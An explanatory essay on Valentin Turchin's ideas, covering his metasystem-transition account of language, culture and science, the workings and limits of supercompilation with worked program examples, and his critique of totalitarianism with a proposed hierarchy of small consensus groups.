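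He also says that no animal can assign names, which now looks too strong. A young bottlenose dolphin develops its own whistle, which works much like a personal name. Other dolphins copy it, and the owner calls back when it hears the copy. But there is no comparable evidence that dolphins invent words for fish or boats and combine them into statements, so human language remains very different.

Language began as a means of communication, but Turchin's most original point is that it has a second use, modeling, which does not need a listener. He imagines a scout called Uu, who is watching enemies go in and out of a cave. Uu bends a finger whenever a man enters and unbends one whenever a man leaves. His fingers are a model of the cave, and when the enemies depart, he can tell from them how many have stayed behind in ambush. He could report this to his tribe, but he would have reason to count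 even if he were alone.

The model represents numbers that Uu's brain cannot. According to Turchin, people recognize sets of up to four objects at a glance, and nearly everyone sees nine or ten as "many". If 25 men go in and 13 come out, an unaided brain has no concept for the remainder. Fingers, pebbles and later written numerals supply the missing concepts from outside the brain. An astronomer who calculates where a planet will be next month does essentially what Uu did, and Turchin describes art, philosophy and science as the building of such models.

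The two uses of language support each other. When someone says that there are wolves in the next forest, an association that existed in one head forms in others. Members of a society can thus share one model of the world, which all of them add to and later generations inherit. Animals in groups coordinate food and reproduction, but people, in Turchin's phrase, "have contact by brain". Ants are joined so closely that they cannot live alone, and he agrees that an anthill is a metasystem, but he calls it a blind alley because ants cannot build new models of the world.

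For Turchin, culture includes the ways in which society controls how its members behave and think. It also speeds up evolution, because people can try out ideas in their heads instead of waiting generations for natural selection. He insists that no higher being directs people and that individuals have created everything society possesses. Control therefore runs both ways, because people also change the culture that shapes their thinking. This loop describes social life reasonably well, but it does not clearly show that one side stands above the other, as a technician stands above a thermostat.

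The timing is doubtful too, and the archaeological outline in Turchin's book supports Joslyn's objection that culture probably arose together with thinking. In his account, toolmaking advanced and brains grew in parallel from the time of the oldest stone tools he describes, which he dated to about 700,000 years ago, until some 40,000 years ago. Archaeologists now date the earliest stone tools to around three million years ago, when brains were far smaller than ours. Chimpanzee groups also differ in how they use tools, and the young learn these habits from their elders without language. Some culture therefore came before fully human thought, although culture in Turchin's narrower sense, a model of the world held in language, does require minds that can invent and learn names.

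In Turchin's account, names also give rise to the concept of "I." He compared an animal's brain to a mirror that reflects everything except itself, whereas a person who has a name can become a subject of his or her own sentences. In 1970, however, the American psychologist Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees used a mirror to find and touch marks he had painted on their faces, so they evidently recognized themselves without names. Language may still be necessary for people to reflect on their own lives and deaths, the part of self-knowledge that interested Turchin most.

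### Social norms and critical thinking

Turchin finds the same kind of transition repeated within culture. Animals pursue whatever satisfies them, and instinct sets what that is. In human society, according to Turchin, what people say and do begins to change what satisfies them. A hunter may endure hunger and cold for the sake of a skill that others admire. Social norms result from this control over the standard of satisfaction. Turchin compares the norms of early societies to instincts because each person accepts them without question, though they change over time.

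The next level is critical thinking, in which people use language to talk about language. They ask why they think as they do and whether they could think differently, and they separate a word from the thing it means. Grammar and logic belong to this level. Turchin calls thinking without it precritical or "primitive", and takes his examples largely from the French anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl. To people who have never examined the link between a name and a thing, it seems as real as the link between lightning and thunder. They may then keep a king's true name secret for fear that an enemy could harm him through it. A word also brings absent things to mind, so a word for a spirit seems as trustworthy as a word for the sun.

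This is an ingenious explanation of magic, but the evidence for a general "primitive" mind is weak. Turchin says that precritical thinking is remarkably insensitive to experience, but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. The artist George Catlin drew many buffalo while living among the Mandans of North America. A Mandan man told him that he had put the buffalo in his book, because there had been fewer since. Turchin treats this as a failure to separate pictures from things. But the man had noticed a real decline and connected it with a recent event, so he was using experience, even if he got the cause wrong.

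Lévy-Bruhl himself gave up the idea that a "prelogical" mentality belonged to particular peoples, in notebooks published in 1949, after his death. Some twenty years later, Turchin dismissed Lévy-Bruhl's other concepts as vague but kept an interest in "prelogical" because it resembled his own "precritical". He admitted that modern people sometimes think this way too, and he described critical thinking as a norm of a society, not a capacity of its members. That version is easier to defend, since people everywhere can doubt a claim, while some societies have schools and written arguments that encourage them to do so regularly.

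Turchin argued that changes in culture must explain civilization, because it is at most 6,000 years old, whereas people have been biologically modern for at least 40,000 years. Fossils now put the origin of our species at about 300,000 years ago, which strengthens the argument.

### Science as the highest level

In Turchin's account, science adds control over both observation and language. Theory directs observation through experiments, and scientists deliberately construct theories in a formal language. Turchin dates the transition to Europe in the early seventeenth century, the time of Galileo and Francis Bacon. The order of the steps is better documented here than anywhere earlier in the sequence, but the date is less certain because Ibn al-Haytham ran controlled experiments on light in Cairo about six centuries before Galileo.

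Because theories are models made of language, scientists can replace them as they would replace old tools. Turchin compares rival theories by their generality, predictions and simplicity, but his decisive test is whether a theory helps science expand into new areas. The astronomies of Ptolemy and Copernicus both described the motions of the planets. Newton's laws, which also covered comets, grew out of the Copernican system and could hardly have grown out of the Ptolemaic one.

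Science can then become an object of scientific study. Turchin distinguishes metascience, which studies the language and concepts of theories, from the science of science, which studies research as a social activity. He thought both were urgent because researchers could no longer keep up with what others had published. American scientists estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of research and development could be avoided if people knew of similar work already done. In the Soviet Union, the share of applications to certify inventions for coal-cutting machines that examiners rejected as repetitions rose from 40 per cent in 1946 to 85 per cent in 1961. Turchin proposed formalizing scientific language completely, so that machines could sort and retrieve results and people could plan research on clear principles.

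Loren Graham wrote in the foreword to Turchin's book that he knew of no other author who had built science so thoroughly into a scheme of physical and biological evolution. Turchin concluded that science is the highest known level of organization in the universe, since nobody has found any sign of a higher one. But in his theory a higher level controls the level below it, and governments decide much of what scientists study and whether they may work at all. Turchin himself lost his laboratory for political reasons. He argued that science should guide society as a whole, so his ranking partly described what he hoped for.

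Turchin also supported the special place of science with growth figures from the 1960s, drawing on books by the Soviet researcher G. N. Dobrov and the historian Derek Price. He wrote that population, production and science were growing at rates of roughly 1:2:4. He called this healthy and compared it to an evolving animal whose muscles grow faster than its body and whose brain grows faster still. With population growing at about 2 per cent a year, the ratio implies that science grows at 8 per cent and doubles about every nine years. That rate is close to his figures for the number of scientists in the United States (doubling every 10 years) and the Soviet Union (every 7), but well above the rates for scientists in Western Europe (every 15) or for journal articles (every 12 to 15).

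Turchin knew that growth at these rates could not last. He put the share of people working in science at 0.5 to 1 per cent in the most developed countries, and reported that few expected it to pass 25 per cent. If science had kept growing four times as fast as population, the share would have gone from 1 to 25 per cent in about 55 years. In rich countries today, still only about one worker in a hundred is a researcher, and world population growth has fallen below 1 per cent a year.

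Under Turchin's law of branching growth, the level directly below a new controller multiplies. Even while it lasted, the rapid growth of science was therefore odd evidence that science stood at the top. If the law applied to science in the 1960s, the rapid increase in scientists and papers suggested that something above science was already beginning to form. Turchin's science of science would fit that description, but he presented it as a response to the growth in papers, whereas under his law it should have helped to cause that growth.

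## Supercompilation, or programs that control programs

On a computer, a person can deliberately add a level of control and measure the result, which is impossible with past transitions such as the origin of nerve cells or language. Turchin began to do this in Moscow in the early 1970s. He designed the supercompiler, a program that takes another program as input, follows the ways it could run, and writes a new program that gives the same results with less work. He saw this as a metasystem transition inside a machine.

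### A program as an object of control

Computing had levels of control before Turchin's work. Principia Cybernetica Web counts Fortran, an early programming language that did not depend on a particular machine, as a metasystem transition. The machine's program was no longer the top level of control, because a translator produced it from what the user had written. But an ordinary translator works on the text of a program without running it.

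In *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986), Turchin treats a program as a machine, which people understand by observing how it works. The supercompiler, whose name combines "supervise" and "compile", runs the program, analyses its operation and builds a model of it, which is the new program. Turchin argues against improving programs by applying rewriting rules to the text one at a time, as if deriving theorems from axioms.

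For one program to work on another, the lower program has to become data. Otherwise the computer would carry out its function calls instead of examining them. Turchin solved this with a code that replaces variables and calls with inert symbols. He also proved that no such code can leave all ordinary data unchanged. If a code turned a program fragment E into a piece of data M and left M unchanged, E and M would have the same code, and nobody could tell which one it stood for. Each new level therefore needs another layer of coding.

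Turchin designed his language Refal so that a computer could make metasystem transitions and repeat them automatically. A Refal program is an ordered list of replacement rules. At each step the computer compares a function call with the left sides of the rules and replaces it with the right side of the first rule that fits. These steps are simple enough for another program to follow easily. He also required the supercompiler to be a Refal program, so that it could take its own text as input.

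Supercompilation only partly fits the general definition of a metasystem transition. The supercompiler controls a single program, so no copies join into a larger whole, and it qualifies only under the later version of the definition, which allows a scale of one. Its control is also temporary, unlike that of an animal's nervous system. When the supercompiler has finished, it discards the original program, and the new program runs alone.

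### Running a program on unknown input

Driving is Turchin's term for running a program on input that is partly or wholly unknown. Variables stand for the unknown parts, so each state of the run, which he calls a configuration, represents a set of possible states. In an ordinary run on known input, each state leads to one next state, but driving splits into branches when the next step depends on an unknown value. One branch may cover the case in which a list is empty, and another the case in which it has a first element. The supercompiler records what each branch assumes.

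Driving without limit would produce a tree of all possible runs. The tree is usually infinite, because a program that works through a list of unknown length may repeat its loop any number of times. The supercompiler makes the tree finite by folding. When a configuration matches an earlier one except for variable names, or is a special case of it, the supercompiler adds an arrow back to the earlier configuration and stops driving that branch. The finished graph is already a program. Configurations that arrows return to become functions, and the divisions become tests.

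### Joining three lists

The function `append` joins two lists. In the usual notation, `[]` is the empty list and `x:xs` is a list with first element `x` and remainder `xs`.

```
append([], ys)   = ys
append(x:xs, ys) = x : append(xs, ys)
```

To join three lists, a programmer can write `append(append(xs, ys), zs)`. This is clear but wasteful, because the inner call builds a temporary list that the outer call takes apart again. Jonsson and Nordlander (2010), in *Positive Supercompilation for a Higher-Order Call-By-Value Language*, take the example from the computer scientist Philip Wadler, whose method of "deforestation" removes such temporary structures. A supercompiler deals with it as follows:

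1. The outer call cannot start until the inner call has produced a first element or an empty list. The supercompiler therefore drives the inner call, which depends on the unknown list `xs`.
2. If `xs` is empty, the inner call returns `ys`, which leaves `append(ys, zs)`.
3. If `xs` has the form `x:xs'`, the inner call gives `x : append(xs', ys)`. The outer call can now output `x`, which leaves `append(append(xs', ys), zs)`.
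4. This remainder is the starting expression with `xs'` in place of `xs`, so the supercompiler folds it back to the start and names that configuration `h1`.
5. The expression `append(ys, zs)` from step 2 develops in the same way. It gives `zs` if `ys` is empty. Otherwise it outputs one element and returns to itself, so it becomes a second function, `h2`.

The new program is:

```
h1([], ys, zs)   = h2(ys, zs)
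h1(x:xs, ys, zs) = x : h1(xs, ys, zs)
h2([], zs)       = zs
h2(y:ys, zs)     = y : h2(ys, zs)
```

Suppose `xs` and `ys` have ten elements each. In the original program, the inner `append` makes 11 calls, one for each element of `xs` and one for the empty list at the end. The outer `append` goes through the temporary list of 20 elements and makes 21 calls, for a total of 32. In the new program, `h1` and `h2` make 11 calls each, for a total of 22. If `xs` has *n* elements and `ys` has *m*, the total falls from 2*n* + *m* + 2 to *n* + *m* + 2. The length of `zs` does not matter, because neither program copies it.

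The order of transformation is essential here. Jonsson and Nordlander also tried the example with a method that fully transforms the inner call before the outer one. It split the expression too early, and the temporary list remained in the result.

### Generalization and the test for endless growth

Folding alone is not enough if the first and third lists are the same, as in `append(append(xs, ys), xs)`. After one element, the remaining expression is `append(append(xs', ys), x:xs')`, and each further step adds another element in front of the last list. None of these growing expressions is a special case of the original, which requires the two lists to be equal, so driving would never end.

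Turchin's 1986 paper relied on judging when a configuration was dangerously close to an earlier one, and it raised the question of how to guarantee a finite graph without settling it. Glück and Sørensen, in *A Roadmap to Metacomputation by Supercompilation*, use a test from the algebra of symbolic expressions, homeomorphic embedding. An expression *s* is embedded in *t* if deleting parts of *t* can produce *s*, where one variable counts as good as another. Three rules define the relation:

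- Any variable is embedded in any other variable.
- *s* is embedded in *h*(*t*₁, …, *tₙ*) if it is embedded in at least one of the arguments *tᵢ*.
- *h*(*s*₁, …, *sₙ*) is embedded in *h*(*t*₁, …, *tₙ*) if each *sᵢ* is embedded in the corresponding *tᵢ*.

For example, *c*(*b*) is embedded in *c*(*a*(*b*)) because deleting *a* from the second expression gives the first. But *a*(*c*(*b*)) is not embedded in it, because deletion cannot change the order of *a* and *c*. The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved that every infinite sequence of expressions built from a finite set of symbols contains an expression that is embedded in a later one. So a supercompiler that stops driving whenever an ancestor is embedded in the current configuration cannot go on forever.

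When the test stops a branch, the supercompiler folds if the new configuration is a special case of the old one. Otherwise it generalizes, keeping what the two expressions have in common and replacing the differences with variables. In the example this gives `append(append(u, ys), v)`. The supercompiler discards the tree grown from the first expression and starts again from the general one, with `u` and `v` both set to `xs`. This is the problem of joining three lists, so the result is `h1(xs, ys, xs)`. If the two expressions have nothing in common at the top, the supercompiler splits the later one into smaller parts and handles them separately.

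The test detects only possible growth, so it can stop a branch too soon. In step 3 of the three-list example, the expression briefly becomes `append(x : append(xs', ys), zs)`. The starting expression is embedded in it, and generalizing there would give `append(v, zs)` and keep the temporary list. Glück and Sørensen avoid this by applying the test only at configurations where a run could take different paths, but a program with an unconditional loop can then keep the supercompiler running forever.

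### A string matcher that stops repeating itself

A naive string matcher looks for a pattern, such as AAB, by comparing it letter by letter with the start of a text. When a letter differs, the matcher moves the pattern one place along the text and starts comparing again. If the text begins AAA, the third comparison fails. The matcher then goes back to the text's second letter and compares it with A, even though it has just found an A there.

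In 1977 Donald Knuth, James Morris and Vaughan Pratt published an algorithm that avoids these repetitions by first working out from the pattern how far to skip after each kind of failure. As Sørensen, Glück and Jones (1996) showed in *A positive supercompiler*, supercompilation can derive nearly the same matcher automatically from the naive one. On the branch where the first letter is A, the supercompiler substitutes A for that letter throughout the configuration, including in the copy of the text that the matcher keeps for starting again. If the third comparison fails, this copy begins with two A's. The supercompiler can therefore carry out the repeated comparison of the second letter itself, and the finished program has to look only at the third letter. After folding, there are three functions, one for each row of this table:

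| Matched so far | Next letter is A | Next letter is B | Any other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | Nothing | Nothing |
| A | AA | Nothing | Nothing |
| AA | AA | Pattern found | Nothing |

On a long text made up only of A's, the naive matcher makes three comparisons at nearly every position, while the new one makes two because it checks first for B and then for A. If the pattern is nine A's followed by a B, the naive matcher makes ten comparisons and the new one still makes two.

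Sørensen and colleagues call their supercompiler positive because it records only the comparisons that succeed. Their matcher therefore still sometimes checks whether a letter is A just after finding that it isn't. Turchin's version also records failures, so it can remove these checks. Deforestation records neither, and it builds the pattern into the matcher without making it any faster.

Sørensen proved that positive supercompilation speeds programs up by at most a constant factor. The factor can depend on the starting expression, as it does here on the length of the pattern, but it stays bounded however large the input is. The method can remove waste from a slow sorting program, for example, but it doesn't turn the underlying algorithm into a fundamentally faster one.

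### The Futamura projections

The matcher shows a supercompiler acting as a specializer. A specializer, *spec*, takes a program *p* with two inputs and a value *a* for the first of them, and it produces a program that needs only the second:

*spec*(*p*, *a*) = *pₐ*, where *pₐ*(*b*) = *p*(*a*, *b*).

In 1971 the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura saw what follows if *p* is an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in another language. An interpreter *int* takes a source program and that program's input, so int(source, input) is the output the source program should give. The formulas leave out the coding of programs as data.

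| Formula | What it yields | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *spec*(*int*, *source*) = *target* | A compiled program | *target*(*input*) = *int*(*source*, *input*) |
| *spec*(*spec*, *int*) = *compiler* | A compiler | *compiler*(*source*) = *spec*(*int*, *source*) = *target* |
| *spec*(*spec*, *spec*) = *cogen* | A compiler generator | *cogen*(*int*) = *spec*(*spec*, *int*) = *compiler* |

Each line uses only the definition of *spec*. In the second line, the specializer processes its own text, with the interpreter as the fixed input. The result is a program that takes a source program and returns a compiled one. Someone who wants a new programming language could therefore write only an interpreter, which is much easier than writing a compiler, and obtain the compiler automatically.

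Turchin independently rediscovered the compiler result some years after Futamura, and he also found the compiler generator. He regarded each projection as a further metasystem transition, since a specializer takes control of the previous top-level expression. *The Concept of Supercompilation*, a web page on the method, calls metasystem transition theory its "philosophy". But the projections don't depend on the theory, and Futamura reached them without it. Sørensen and colleagues also define driving without it, as the rules of an ordinary interpreter extended to cover unknown values. So the theory helped Turchin find the method, but the method's success is not much evidence for the theory's account of evolution.

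### When another level adds nothing

It is natural to continue the table and apply the compiler generator to the specializer. Since *cogen*(*p*) = *spec*(*spec*, *p*) for every program *p*, putting *spec* in place of *p* gives:

*cogen*(*spec*) = *spec*(*spec*, *spec*) = *cogen*.

The generator reproduces its own text exactly. Another round gives the same text again, so the series of projections ends with the third.

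This happens because a specializer preserves what a program computes. The generator gives the same output as the specializer would give when applied to itself, only sooner, so repeating the step produces nothing new. A program that improved itself only by this kind of specialization would gain speed once and then stop. The equation does not apply to software that changes what it computes, such as a supercompiler with a better rule for generalization or an AI system that helps to design its successor, so it neither limits how far such software could improve nor gives a reason to expect large improvements.

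Turchin expected a great deal from repeated transitions. In *Program transformation with metasystem transitions* (1993), he calls the stairway effect, by which one transition makes the next possible, the essence of evolution and says that machine intelligence requires it. He writes S₂ > S₁ when S₂ examines, controls and manipulates S₁, so a supercompiler at work on a function F with data D is Scp > F > D. His proposal was to insert an interpreter, Int, between the supercompiler and the function:

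Scp > Int > F > D.

Turchin tested his interpreter on a function that changes every *a* in a string to *b*, followed by one that changes every *b* to *c*. If each function outputs its letters as it goes, the ordinary supercompiler merges the two passes into one. If each collects its result in a variable and releases it only at the end, the ordinary supercompiler has to generalize and ends up with the original two passes. The interpreter takes a compact description of all possible runs of the function and can work through a run from the end as well as from the beginning. Placing it between the supercompiler and the program lets the same supercompilation algorithm merge the two passes.

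Turchin worked out these transformations by hand because his supercompiler did not yet have such an interpreter. They show that an extra level can help, but the gain came from the interpreter's ability to examine runs in both directions, which Turchin had to invent. He suggested that more interpreters might bring further gains, but found this hard to check by hand.

### From a slow prototype to self-application

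The supercompiler that Turchin's group built at City College put the first projection into practice. Turchin defined a small language similar to Fortran by writing an interpreter for it in about 70 lines of Refal. He then supercompiled the interpreter together with a short program that computes factorials. The supercompiler considered 44 configurations as possible parts of the new program and kept ten. The new program ran about 40 times as fast as the interpreted original, and a small Lisp program sped up by about as much.

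These figures show that the supercompiler removed most of the overhead of interpretation, but not that it was a good compiler, since any compiler removes much of that overhead and Turchin didn't compare it with an ordinary one. It was also very slow, taking nearly two minutes on an IBM/370 mainframe to process the factorial program, which was only a few lines long. Turchin hoped that a proper compiler for Refal would make the supercompiler 10 to 20 times faster, and that supercompiling the supercompiler would make it about 40 times faster again, for a combined speedup of 400 to 800 times.

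The second step required self-application, and in 1986 Turchin considered his program "too big and too slow" to process itself as a whole. He compared the problem to one with early aircraft, where a more powerful engine also weighed more. Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard in Copenhagen had already applied a specializer to itself and obtained compilers and a compiler generator for simple languages. Their program was much simpler, and a person had to mark in advance which calls it should eliminate.

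Andrei Nemytykh, Victoria Pinchuk and Turchin built a self-applicable supercompiler in 1996 by restricting its input to a simplified form of Refal and letting it compute directly, without interpretation, wherever it had all the data it needed. This was an important step for the theory, but the program was a small model working on a reduced language. It did not achieve Turchin's original aim of a fully automatic supercompiler powerful enough to make compilers for practical languages.

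Supercompilation faced a more demanding test in Haskell, a language whose programmers often pass temporary lists from one function to another. In 2010 Neil Mitchell reported that adding his supercompiler to the standard Haskell compiler made some programs run more than twice as fast. This is a much stronger result than Turchin's factor of 40 because Mitchell's baseline was a good compiler. However, the programs were small benchmarks, which suit a method that has to trace everything a program could do.

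### Proving things by running programs

Supercompilation can also serve as a method of proof. Turchin gave his supercompiler a program that checks whether 11011110 + *x* = 100010100 in binary arithmetic, with *x* unknown. It returned a program that answers "true" only when *x* is 110110. In decimal, the equation is 222 + 54 = 276. The supercompiler had in effect subtracted by running addition with an unknown.

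Folding makes it possible to prove results that hold for infinitely many inputs. One example is the claim that appending the empty list to any list leaves that list unchanged. Glück and Sørensen supercompile a program that compares `append(xs, [])` with `xs`. The new program goes through `xs` one element at a time and can only return "true". Its loop corresponds to mathematical induction because each case refers to a shorter one, so the claim holds for lists of every length.

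The same technique can verify systems of unlimited size. Alexei Lisitsa and Andrei Nemytykh applied a Refal supercompiler to the protocols that keep copies of data consistent when several processors share a memory. The user writes a program that simulates the protocol for an unknown number of processors and an unknown series of events, and checks that the final state is safe. If no branch of the supercompiled program can return "false", the protocol is safe for any number of processors, which testing could not establish because it could cover only some of the cases.

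A supercompiler needs to achieve less for verification than for compiling. According to *Finite Countermodel Based Verification for Program Transformation (A Case Study)* (2015), the program it produces may only reformulate the original, and is only sometimes more efficient. A reformulation is enough for verification if it makes a property obvious. Slow supercompilation is also more acceptable for a single proof than for every build of a program. But verification can be inconclusive, because generalization may discard a fact that the proof needs, leaving a branch that returns "false" but might not correspond to any real run.

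### Why ordinary compilers do without it

In 1998 Turchin co-founded a company, SuperCompilers, LLC, and a supercompiler for the programming language Java was meant to bring the method into wide use. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicted in his *Profile of Valentin Turchin* that the Java supercompiler, once widely used, would make the internet "100 times smarter" on the same hardware. This did not happen, and Java systems still rely on compilers that optimize a program while it runs and concentrate on its most-used parts.

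Compile time is one reason. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) explains that conventional compilers, such as those built on the widely used LLVM framework, use quick analysis and quick changes to give programmers fast feedback. A supercompiler checks new configurations against their ancestors and may discard large parts of its tree when it generalizes.

The new program can also be much larger than the old one, since driving may make a separate copy of the same code for each set of assumptions. Sørensen and colleagues mention this problem but leave it aside. They also warn that careless driving can duplicate a computation and turn a polynomial-time program into an exponential-time one. Turchin gave the example of a function that returns three copies of its argument. If the supercompiler substitutes an unfinished calculation for the argument, the new program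 does the calculation three times. He prevented this with a check that finishes such calculations first. Researchers were still studying code growth in 2020, when *Optimizing Program Size Using Multi-result Supercompilation* built on the idea of generating several equivalent programs from which a user can choose a smaller one.

Supercompilation can also change what a faulty program does. Many languages calculate a function's arguments before they call the function. If the calculation never ends, neither does the program, even if the function ignores the argument. A supercompiler that works from the outside in drops the unused calculation, and the program ends normally. Turchin thought this was hardly a risk. Jonsson and Nordlander consider it a defect, because it hides a bug from the programmer and makes a program's behaviour depend on whether someone has optimized it. Their supercompiler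 moves a calculation only when the function is certain to need its result, and they prove that it always finishes and preserves the program's meaning. But it misses some savings that Wadler's method finds, such as removing the second of two temporary lists that a function reads in parallel.

Their proof applies only to pure languages, in which functions do nothing except return values. In C, Java and Python, a function may also change memory, write to a file or print a message, and the order of these effects matters, so the supercompiler can rearrange the program far less freely. Supercompilation works best in pure languages, but these have few users, and the standard Haskell compiler already removes many temporary lists with methods that need much less computation.

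Mainstream compilers can adopt a method even when it takes a lot of computing time, as they have with superoptimization, which searches through huge numbers of possible instruction sequences for a better one. The superoptimizer Souper checks each candidate with an automatic solver. *PrediPrune* (2025) reports that Souper reduced the size of the compiler Clang 3.9 by 4.4 per cent, and that both LLVM and Microsoft Visual C++ have adopted Souper despite its slow search. Souper works on short fragments of code, so a compiler can use it on some of them and leave the rest of the program alone. Supercompilation, however, saves most when it follows calls from one function into another. A small change in one of these functions can change when the embedding test stops a branch, and so the whole result, which makes it hard for programmers to predict how supercompilation will affect speed.

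By 2026, researchers had several approaches to aggressive optimization. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* sorts them by whether analyzing the program or changing it takes more work. Supercompilation is hard to place in this scheme because the analysis itself builds the new program. Other work still uses its ideas as background. *Compiling by Proving* (2025), which describes how to optimize programs in any language from a formal definition of that language, cites the 1996 positive supercompiler. Turchin's interpreters served as the same kind of definition, since each gave the supercompiler all the information it needed about a new language.

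## Joining people into a society, and totalitarianism as the failed way

People who become parts of a larger system may lose their freedom, whereas a program loses nothing when a supercompiler takes control of it. Turchin's theory places culture above thinking, so he expected society to control its members more closely over time. He also lived in a state that already controlled its citizens very closely, and he needed to explain why that state was not what he had in mind.

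Social integration is the joining of individual people into a larger system with its own level of control. In the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin writes that it has never gone on so furiously as now. Modern nations increasingly regulate how their citizens behave and shape their needs, tastes and opinions, and people feel that they are turning into standard parts of a machine. His argument about where this can lead has three steps:

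1. Social integration is necessary. Without it, culture cannot develop further and people cannot gain more power over nature.
2. Individual creativity drives evolution in the present age, because new levels of control now start in people's minds.
3. A society that suppresses creativity in order to integrate its members therefore stops its own development.

The second step depends on Turchin's definition of creativity. He says that nothing produced within an existing system of control is creative, whether it is a computer's output or a person's stereotyped article. A creative act goes outside the system and sets up a new level. By this definition, a state that forbids people to step outside its system forbids creativity. Whether the ban also ruins the state is a question of fact, and the Soviet record is mixed. The state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet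 geneticists could not work freely until the mid-1960s. But the same state launched the first satellite in 1957, and Turchin wrote Refal in one of its institutes. A government can evidently encourage invention in some fields while forbidding new ideas in others, at least for a few decades.

Even if all three steps are right, they show only that integration without freedom fails, not that integration with freedom is possible. Turchin calls his belief that it is possible the optimistic answer, and says it amounts to believing that human beings can continue the evolution they have begun. He expects each stage of integration to impose some outward limits while freeing the core of the personality, where creativity comes from. His evidence is a comparison with the cells of a body.

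### The totalitarian person

People who think freedom and integration can't be combined have to choose between them. Individualists choose freedom, and treat society as an arrangement for living side by side and increasing everyone's private benefit. Turchin thinks this takes away any higher meaning from life, and that individualism has survived only by depending on traditional religions that disapprove of it. As those religions collapse, he argues, individualism spreads, and totalitarianism eventually arises as a protest against it.

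Totalitarianism puts social integration ahead of individual freedom. One person or a small group heads a state hierarchy, every citizen has to accept the official ideology as a personal worldview, and people keep only as much freedom as they need to carry out orders. Turchin says that such a state also produces a type of person to suit it, whose main characteristic is a set of prohibitions he cannot break. A scientist of this type may be full of curiosity but lose it when he comes near certain subjects. A soldier who would die for his country trembles before its leader. Someone who thinks himself honest repeats what he knows to be a lie without connecting the lie with his honesty. Such people may even kill because "it is necessary", without ever asking whether it is.

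In return they get the feeling of belonging to an enormous whole. Turchin holds that people have an inborn need for social integration, and that totalitarianism is strong because it partly satisfies this need. But its unity is false because it comes from smoothing out the differences among people until they lose what makes them human. He calls the result "the abortion of social integration" and says it is doomed to rot and decay.

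The decay leads back to individualism. A person who becomes aware of his slavery no longer wants unity, comradeship or military might, and wants only to live as he likes. But he grew up in fear, so he says this in a whisper at most, and he submits to everything because he has no beliefs. Turchin thinks totalitarianism and individualism will keep producing each other until people deliberately pursue an integration that preserves creative freedom.

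Before Turchin, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm (in 1941) and the philosopher Hannah Arendt (in 1951) also argued that lonely people turn to totalitarian movements. History gives this half of the cycle little support. Russia in 1917 was a country of peasants, most of whom belonged to the Orthodox Church and held land through village communes, so it was hardly too individualist. Even in Germany, which seems a better case, the Nazi Party recruited members faster in towns with more clubs and associations, according to a 2017 study by the economists Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth. Britain and the United States, with their strong individualist traditions, did not become totalitarian.

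The other half of the argument, that totalitarianism leads to a cowardly private selfishness, is more convincing because it rests on what Turchin saw around him. His forecast of decay is harder to judge because he set no time limit. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about twenty years after he finished the book, but North Korea has lasted since 1948.

### *The Inertia of Fear*

Turchin developed his criticism of Soviet society in *The Inertia of Fear*, which began as a samizdat essay in 1968 and took thirteen years to reach its final form. By the end of 1975 he had begun to expand the essay into a much longer work. *A Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground bulletin on human rights in the Soviet Union, listed the first part of this longer version, "Totalitarianism", among the new samizdat in its issue of 31 December. According to the entry, Turchin called himself a positivist and a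 socialist, though not a Marxist, and supported gradual democratic change.

The text soon returned to the Soviet Union by radio. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station in Munich, began broadcasting it in Russian on 21 November 1977 in the programme *Unpublished Works of Soviet Authors* (1977). The first instalment included a preface called "Seven Years Later", which fits a revision made around 1975. By 9 December the station had reached the tenth instalment, on totalitarianism and the economy. Khronika Press in New York published the Russian book at about this time. Josephson (1983) dates it to 1977 in a review that shares the English edition's title, *The Inertia of Fear and the Scientific Worldview*, but other accounts say 1978.

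For the 1981 English edition, translated by Guy Daniels, Turchin expanded the cybernetic theory of society and added an introduction for American readers. He divided it into three parts, "Totalitarianism", "Socialism" and "Totalitarianism or Socialism?", and nearly two-thirds of the book comes after the first part. So the book is a proposal for a different society as well as what Joslyn called a scathing indictment.

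The title *The Inertia of Fear* compares fear to a moving body, which continues to move after the force that set it in motion has stopped. Mass terror ended soon after Stalin died in 1953, but the fear it had created remained. One of the first chapters is called "Reaching a Steady State", a phrase an engineer might use for a reactor that has finished starting up. On this reading, the system needed terror to start up, but could then run on much less violence because everyone remembered what had happened. Turchin's own case fits this reading. The state never sent him to a camp, but what it did to him was enough to warn his colleagues.

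Inertia also makes gradual reform a reasonable hope, since fear that nothing sustains should eventually fade. But the state still carried out arrests and dismissals, though fewer than under Stalin, and these renewed the fear whenever it began to fade.

In the book, Turchin defined socialism not as the Soviet system but as "a religion which proclaims the integration of mankind as its supreme goal". By religion he meant a person's highest desires, with or without a belief in the supernatural. Joslyn explains that a person's goals form a hierarchy. Someone flicks a switch to turn on the light, in order to read a report, in order to do well at work, and so on up to some goal that nothing further justifies. For socialists, that highest goal is the good of the whole society. Socialism in this sense gives people the larger purpose that Turchin thought individualism lacked, but the definition does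 not by itself protect anyone's freedom, because a totalitarian leader could accept it too.

The protection would have to come from how people organize. Turchin distinguishes two kinds of tie. M-bonds connect people to those they merely know of, such as celebrities, strangers and most politicians. V-bonds, which people have with family, friends and close colleagues, take a long time to form and are more creative. Nobody can maintain a hundred v-bonds. Representative government depends on m-bonds, because voters know their leaders mainly through the media. Turchin proposed to build the whole political order out of v-bonds instead. Groups of perhaps ten relatives and friends would each choose one member, by consensus, to sit in a group at the next level. Those representatives would have time to get to know one another before choosing someone for the level above, and groups could recall representatives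 from higher levels.

Joslyn calculates that such a structure has log *N* / log *v* levels, where *N* is the population and *v* is the size of each group. For five billion people in groups of ten, this is about 9.7. A person who belongs to a group at each of *l* levels has *l*(*v* − 1) bonds, so the president of the world would have 9.7 × 9, or about 87. That is close to the limit on how many such ties anyone can have, and the president would also need time to do the job.

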